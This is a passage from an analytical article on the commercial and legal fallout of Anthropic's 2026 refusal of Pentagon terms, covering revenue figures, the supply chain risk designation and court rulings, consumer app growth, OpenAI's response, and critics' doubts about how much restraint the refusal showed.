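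Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stood, it could lose half or more of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. Lin blocked the broadest measures with an injunction within a month. Reuters later wrote that, according to the company, the designation had already cost it billions. Outsiders have not been able to check either the forecast or the later claim.

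The dispute also put off some investors. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic went ahead with its plans for a stock market listing, so other investors were evidently still interested.

Anthropic's overall revenue still grew. According to its filings, revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so revenue from July to September exceeded that of the previous six months. Anthropic may still have lost business, as claimed, and might otherwise have grown faster, but growth from other customers outweighed any loss.

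Ramp's payments data can't show whether the refusal added to that growth by attracting businesses or slowed it by deterring them. Anthropic's share of business customers in the data nearly doubled in the year to March 2026, but eleven of those twelve months came before the break with the Pentagon, when businesses were already choosing Claude.

### Did popularity give Anthropic leverage?

If consumers gave Anthropic any power over the Pentagon, it should have been greatest in the first week of March, but Hegseth still signed the designation while Claude was first on Apple's US chart. Michael was still trying to close a deal the next morning. The war explains this better than public pressure does, because American forces were using Claude in Iran and Michael's department had no replacement ready.

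The courts decided the cases on legal questions, not on Claude's popularity. Lin ruled on speech, fair procedure and the limits of a statute, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on how far judges should defer to the defence secretary. A surge in customers could have hurt Anthropic's case, because the company had to show that the government was doing it serious harm, but there is no sign that either court considered the downloads. Officials probably kept talking to Anthropic more because they wanted what Mythos offered than because of Claude's success in the App Store.

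Public anger had more effect on OpenAI than on the Pentagon because OpenAI, unlike the Pentagon, had customers who could leave. Within three days, OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to add limits on surveillance.

Consumer revenue made the lost contract easier to bear. Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $8.3 million a month on average. Claude's phone apps took in an estimated $97.2 million in July, nearly twelve times as much, and about $90 million more than in January. Nobody has shown how much of that increase the dispute caused, but even a tenth of it, about $9 million, would be more than the contract could have paid in an average month.

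That comparison makes Anthropic's decision look better than it should, because most of the money at risk lay outside the contract. The company feared losing billions from defence contractors and other customers, while its apps took in only a little over $600 million from January to September. New app subscribers could not have made up for those losses if the government had been able to enforce Hegseth's original ban, so Lin's injunction did more than the App Store to protect Anthropic's income.

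### Does the market reward restraint?

Some observers concluded from the surge that an AI company can profit from keeping limits on its technology. This matters because a company that expects to lose customers by being careful has a reason to be less careful. Refusing its most powerful customer at least did not ruin Anthropic, which gained millions of users and grew quickly for the rest of the year.

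Critics have questioned how much restraint Anthropic had shown for the public to reward. Claude was still being used in a war after the public began to celebrate the company's stand. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and said it had killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

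This answer is consistent with what Anthropic had said all along. Its limit on weapons covers only fully autonomous ones, so an officer may still use Claude to help choose a target. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. So someone who switched to Claude to avoid paying for AI in warfare had misunderstood Anthropic's position. Anthropic couldn't tell its new customers whether the Pentagon had respected the two limits, because it could not see how the military used its models.

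Another objection is that the refusal changed little except who did the work. OpenAI, xAI and Google now supply the Pentagon, and a model that analyses Americans' location records does the same harm whoever makes it. Anthropic never claimed it could keep AI out of the military. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and said only that it could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon demanded. The refusal may still have had an indirect benefit, because without Anthropic's example OpenAI would have faced much less pressure to restrict the use of purchased data. No similar restriction is publicly known for xAI.

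ChatGPT also grew, though its market share fell. It had more users and more app revenue in the autumn than before OpenAI signed the Pentagon deal. Any customer backlash against OpenAI for accepting the deal was short-lived, even if customers rewarded Anthropic for refusing. An executive who looked only at sales could reasonably conclude that either choice was safe.

Anthropic could also afford to refuse more easily than most companies. The contract's full $200 million is about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and most of its income came from large business customers who were buying a product they already liked. A small image-recognition company might earn 80% of its revenue from the military. If it refused to let the Pentagon use its software for domestic surveillance, it would have no popular app for sympathisers to download, and a supply chain risk designation could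 close it within months. The trade associations that supported Anthropic in court were worried about cases like this. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such a company has more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms than it had before the dispute.
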